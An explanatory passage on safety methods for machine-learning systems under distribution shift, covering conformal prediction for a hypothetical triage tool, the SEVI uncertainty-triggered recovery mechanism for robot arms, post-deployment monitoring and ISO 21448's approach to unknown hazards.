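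The guarantee assumes that the new patient is like the other 19, so her score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. It therefore has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being among the lowest 18, in which case the set contains the right answer. (Tied scores can only raise this probability.) For a target of 1 − α and n calibration patients, the cut-off is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

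This argument holds only if the 20 patients are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Exchangeability is slightly weaker than the i.i.d. assumption, but it still fails if the new patient comes from the referral centre and the other 19 came from the hospital.

The 90% is also an average over patients and calibration samples. If 5% of patients are in danger, a tool that tells everyone to wait is right 95% of the time, so it meets the target while missing every emergency. The hospital can calibrate separately on patients who were in danger, but a 99% target requires at least 99 such patients, because with fewer the required rank is higher than the number of scores. To find 99 patients with the rare condition, the hospital would have to see about 990,000 patients, and the referral centre about 2,000.

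In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) extended the method to changes in the distribution of inputs. They weight each calibration patient by P_deploy(x)/P_train(x), as in Shimodaira's method, and weight the new patient the same way. The cut-off is the lowest score for which the calibration patients at or below it have at least 90% of the total weight, which includes the new patient's. If all the calibration patients together have less than 90%, every answer stays in the set.

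At the referral centre, a patient with the condition has a weight of 500 if the nurse records the rash. Nineteen ordinary calibration patients have a combined weight of about 18, or 3.5% of the total, so the set contains both answers and a doctor sees her, which is right because the tool has no evidence about her condition. With 10,000 ordinary calibration patients, their combined weight is about 95% of the total, and the tool may give her a single wrong answer even though the calibration sample still contains nobody with her condition. The guarantee still holds because it covers the centre's patients on average, and only 5% of them have the condition.

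Like Shimodaira's method, the weighted version needs the right weights and an unchanged P(y | x).

### A robot with two triggers

Calling a doctor takes minutes, but Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that a system making decisions within milliseconds can't wait for a person. It needs something like the train handle, which stops the operation in a reasonable way. Shithil and Liu built such a mechanism in *SEVI* (2026) for robot arms that learn by trial and error. Before each movement, a network called a critic estimates the risk of a future accident and the epistemic uncertainty of that estimate. If either exceeds a threshold, a separate recovery program takes over and moves the arm somewhere safer.

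They tested it on two simulated tasks, removing the middle block from a stack and putting a nut on a peg, and on one real task, plugging in a USB connector with a robot arm. The unfamiliar conditions included new objects, rearranged cables and different camera angles. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe runs the critic flagged and the share of safe runs it did not flag. Random guessing would score 0.5.

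| Task in unfamiliar conditions | Critic with a single risk estimate | Ensemble of five critics | SEVI, risk trigger only | SEVI, both triggers | Unsafe runs SEVI missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 27% |
| Nut | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 52% |
| USB | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 43% |

Without the uncertainty trigger, SEVI did about as well as the ordinary critic, so the improvement comes from treating uncertainty separately. SEVI also reduced accidents. Over three hours of training on the USB task, the arm averaged 35 accidents with the ordinary critic, 32 with SEVI's risk trigger alone and 15 with both triggers. On the nut task, SEVI reduced accidents by only 13% compared with the ordinary critic.

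SEVI's lead over the ensemble is smaller, at 6 to 10 points. Shithil and Liu also emphasise that SEVI is faster, taking 2.6 milliseconds per decision on the real arm against 8.2 for the ensemble. But that arm makes only ten decisions a second, so either would be fast enough. More importantly, they tested the ensemble only on predicting accidents and never used it to trigger the recovery program. An ensemble with the same two triggers might have prevented as many accidents.

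SEVI's critic is a form of evidential deep learning, and the earlier objection to such methods applies to it. Three of its outputs, ν, α and β, determine its uncertainty. The fit to the data depends on α and on β(1 + ν)/(να), while the epistemic uncertainty is β/(ν(α − 1)). When α = 2, the pair ν = 1, β = 1 fits the data as well as the pair ν = 9, β = 1.8, but the first gives an epistemic uncertainty of 1 and the second gives 0.2. A penalty that the designers added determines which pair the network learns.

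The measure may still rank situations usefully. When Shithil and Liu trained the critic on 20, 100 and 200 runs from one part of the USB task, its uncertainty in that part fell each time. They also set the thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed runs, so the trigger depends more on a sensible ranking than on the correct amount of uncertainty.

The unfamiliar USB conditions were easy to detect because their Mahalanobis distance from the familiar runs was above 8.5, compared with an average of about 1.2 for the familiar runs themselves. Subtler changes may be harder to detect. The recovery program also learned from a limited set of human demonstrations, 200 for the USB task, so it may also fail in an unfamiliar situation. Shithil and Liu say they can't guarantee zero accidents.

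### Evidence from use

Procedural safeguards can supply data from the deployment distribution. In a staged release, the referral centre might first run the tool in the background while doctors make every decision, then let it decide for a few patients, and only later for everyone. This limits how many people an undiscovered fault can harm.

However, the centre has to look for the fault, because a patient whom the tool wrongly sends home may die at home or go to another hospital, and the error won't appear in the tool's records. One remedy is for a doctor to check a random 5% of patients before they leave. If the tool misses everyone with the rare condition, it will miss about 50 of the next 1,000 patients at the referral centre, and the checks will have a 92% chance of catching at least one. At the original hospital, 1,000 patients would probably include nobody with the condition, so the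 same checks would find nothing.

Incident reports can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to check for. In *Safety Engineering*, Hansson recommends anonymous reporting because it makes people more willing to report human mistakes. He also recommends letting workers stop a process they think is acutely dangerous. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe using 14 years of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration to study what went wrong with surgical robots and how the surgical teams responded. Many incidents combined several causes, such as a faulty instrument, something the surgeon did and the patient's medical history, and they happened despite the robots' safe-fail mechanisms. Such reports are poor evidence of how often failures occur, since many failures go unreported and the database doesn't count the operations that went well.

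Safeguards can also change how people behave. Hansson mentions drivers who went faster or braked later in cars with better brakes. Nurses who know that the triage tool refers difficult cases to a doctor may likewise look less carefully at the patients it assigns to wait.

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, makes the search for unknown hazards part of development. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera works as designed but can't distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers reduce the known hazardous area by changing the design or restricting where the car may drive. They look for unknown hazardous scenarios through analysis, simulation and road tests, and each one they find becomes a known scenario they can address. They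 must then argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low, and keep monitoring the cars after release.

Nobody can list the unknown scenarios, so the argument has to rely partly on how rarely tests produce a dangerous surprise, and measuring rare events takes a lot of driving. One death in 130 million miles is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as one in about 27 million miles. To show that the rate is below one in 100 million miles, a developer would need about 300 million miles without a death, on roads like those where customers will drive and with no software changes that affect safety.
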